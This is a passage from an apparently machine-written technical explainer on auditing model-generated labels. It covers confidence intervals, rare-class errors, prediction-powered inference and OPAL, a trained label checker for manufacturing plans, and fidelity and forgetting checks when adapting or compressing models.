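| A rare class | 5 | 5 (100%) | 57–100% |

An interval narrows roughly with the square root of the number of items, so the interval for a class with a tenth of the sample is about three times as wide. It would take about 2,000 items in total to check each of ten classes as precisely as the whole set.

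High overall accuracy can hide frequent errors on a rare class. At the hospital site with 11.4 normal films for every tuberculosis film, a random sample of 200 films would contain about 16 with tuberculosis. A detector that missed half of those and labelled everything else correctly would still be 96% accurate.

Checking extra films that the model labelled "tuberculosis" would show how often that label is right, but would not reveal the patients the model missed. Their films are among those labelled "normal", so the user also needs to sample that group and weight the results by the size of each group. If a form of the disease appears in only one film in a thousand, a random sample of 200 films has an 82% chance of containing none.

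The audit should come after any filtering. *MedJev* (2026) describes a medical image model that was right on 62.3% of all test cases, but on 92.7% of the 14.4% it was most confident about. An audit of the filtered cases would give the higher figure, which is the relevant one for the labels used in training. But it would not measure the model's accuracy on the other 85.6%, which the student may also have to handle.

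Correcting the 16 wrong labels barely improves the set, since about 780 others probably remain among the 9,800 unaudited items. Looking for what the errors have in common is more useful, because with unbounded noise most labels in some region may be wrong. If 12 of the 16 errors came from one portable X-ray machine, for example, the user could remove or relabel every film from that machine and audit a fresh sample. Reusing the old sample would make the repair look better than it was, because the user chose the repair by looking at those items.

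### Using an audit to correct an estimate

An audit can also correct statistics that the user computes from the model's labels. Suppose the model labels 30% of the 10,000 films "tuberculosis". In the audit of 200 films, it made 16 errors, labelling 12 healthy films "tuberculosis" and 4 diseased films "normal". It therefore overcounted tuberculosis by 8 films in 200, or 4 percentage points, so the corrected estimate is 26%.

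This is the idea behind *prediction-powered inference*. The corrected estimate has a 95% interval of about ±4 points, compared with ±6 for an estimate from the 200 expert labels alone. It is more precise because the model and the expert usually agree, so the differences between them vary less than the labels do.

Ma and Candès (2026), in *Optimized Labeling Resource Allocation for Prediction-Assisted Inference via OPAL*, make the audit more efficient by sampling some items more often than others. If πᵢ is the probability of sending item i to the expert, the estimate of an average is

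(1/n) Σᵢ [fᵢ + (ξᵢ/πᵢ)(yᵢ − fᵢ)]

Here fᵢ is the model's prediction, yᵢ is the true label, and ξᵢ is 1 if the expert labels the item and 0 otherwise. Dividing by πᵢ corrects for the uneven sampling. An error in an item with a 10% chance of selection counts ten times because it also represents similar items that the expert did not label.

The best items to check are those where the model is likely to be wrong and an error would affect the estimate most. The model's uncertainty helps identify likely errors, but it can be unreliable. OPAL therefore fits a smooth curve that converts uncertainty into a probability of selection, rather than choosing each item's probability separately. It uses the curve that minimises the estimated variance within the labelling budget.

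Ma and Candès tested OPAL on 19,596 chest X-rays, comparing the odds of an enlarged heart in patients under and over 40. About a fifth of the patients were under 40, so random sampling would mostly select X-rays from the older group for labelling. When experts labelled 10% to 20% of the X-rays, OPAL's estimate was about as precise as one that used nearly three times as many randomly chosen labels and no model predictions.

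This advantage would shrink if the source model were wrong with high confidence. OPAL would probably select few items from the region where the model was wrong, and each error found there would get a large weight. For example, an error on an item with a 2% selection probability would count 50 times. The estimate would still be right on average but could vary greatly from one audit to the next.

For a proxy set, the more important limitation is that these methods correct the estimate but leave the training labels unchanged. The user now knows that about 26% of the films show tuberculosis, but the model still labels 30% of them "tuberculosis", and the calculation does not show which labels are wrong. A student trained on the set would still learn the same errors. Ma and Candès kept the classifier fixed in the X-ray test. Another version of OPAL fine-tunes the model as expert labels arrive,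 but this is still meant to make the estimate more precise.

### A trained checker for individual labels

Gross, Spieker and colleagues (2026), in *Semi-Supervised CAPP Transformer Learning via Pseudo-Labeling*, tried to find the wrong labels. Their model turns a description of a part into plans for manufacturing it, such as sand casting followed by milling. In the hardest test, they had trained it on only 1% of all possible parts.

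The checker is a second model, trained to predict whether the first model's plans were right. Its inputs are 132 measurements of the first model's output probabilities, such as how uncertain the model was at each step and whether its uncertainty rose or fell, not information about the part itself. The researchers expected this to work better than a single confidence threshold, because a plan with one uncertain step may be fine and a confident plan may be wrong.

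The model then produced plans for new parts, and the researchers retrained it on the original labelled data plus the plans that the checker accepted. For comparison, they ran the retraining with an equal number of randomly chosen plans instead of the accepted ones. They also retrained the model on the original data alone, since further training can help by itself.

| Model | Test parts with fully correct plans |
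|---|---|
| Original model | 49.1% |
| Retrained on the same labelled data | 51.9% |
| Retrained with randomly chosen plans added | 51.0% |
| Retrained with checker-approved plans added | 60.3% |

The checker's selection scored 11.2 points above the original model and 8.4 above the retrained one. Random selection scored 0.9 points below the retrained model but still above the original. This 0.9-point difference was not statistically significant over five runs, so the random plans were probably useless rather than harmful. Of the plans the checker accepted, 92.4% were correct, compared with 50.2% of the random ones.

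This is good evidence for checking labels when about half of them are wrong. With ten times as much labelled data, the original model was already right on 99.3% of parts and the checker made no useful difference. The data were also synthetic, generated by rules from a complete list of possible parts.

A user without source data would have trouble copying the method, because the checker learned from parts with known plans and the retrained model kept its true labels alongside the new ones. An owner could train a checker before the data disappear and release it with the model. A user could try to train one on audited items, but 16 errors are probably too few to learn from.

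### Matching the check to the later use

For adaptation to a new site, the main check is label accuracy on that site's data, preferably for each class, because later training may not correct the wrong labels. *ProCal* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tracked the clustering method SHOT as it adapted a model from artistic images to clip art. More than 42% of the pseudo-labels were wrong throughout training, and the adapted model ended at 57.3% accuracy. An audit of 200 labels would have shown the problem at the start. At a 42% error rate, about 84 of them would be wrong, which gives a 95% interval of 35% to 49% for the error rate.

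No single threshold for label quality suits every student model, because wrong labels harm some students more than others. The user should therefore keep some expert-labelled items out of training and test the student on them. If the student does no better than the frozen model on these items, the proxy set has not helped.

When the aim is to compress the source model, the user can measure the student's fidelity against that model's own labels, without an expert. The test inputs should come from the setting where the student will work and should not be in the proxy set. If the student matches the source model on the proxy set but not on these inputs, the proxy set probably has poor coverage. Before training starts, the entropy of the class histogram can indicate missing classes, but not missing cases within a class.

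Fidelity tests take little enough compute to run on thousands of inputs, so a user can report agreement for every class and compare probabilities as well as top labels. Agreement on the task does not rule out hidden traits, so a user who suspects one needs a separate test for it.

To check whether a new model has kept its old skills, the user has to test them directly by running it and the frozen model on the same tasks. For a language model, the tests should include written answers, since multiple-choice scores barely changed in cases where the ability to follow instructions collapsed. If the original test data are gone, the user can use public benchmarks or a few hundred handwritten examples.

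An average score can also hide new errors. Zheng and colleagues measure a *forgetting rate*, the adapted model's error rate on examples that the source model had labelled correctly. For SHOT it settled at around 10%, even though adaptation usually raises accuracy on clip art. They measured it on target images, so it covers only errors that adaptation introduced at the new site. To measure how much accuracy the model has lost on the old site's data, the user needs examples that resemble those data.
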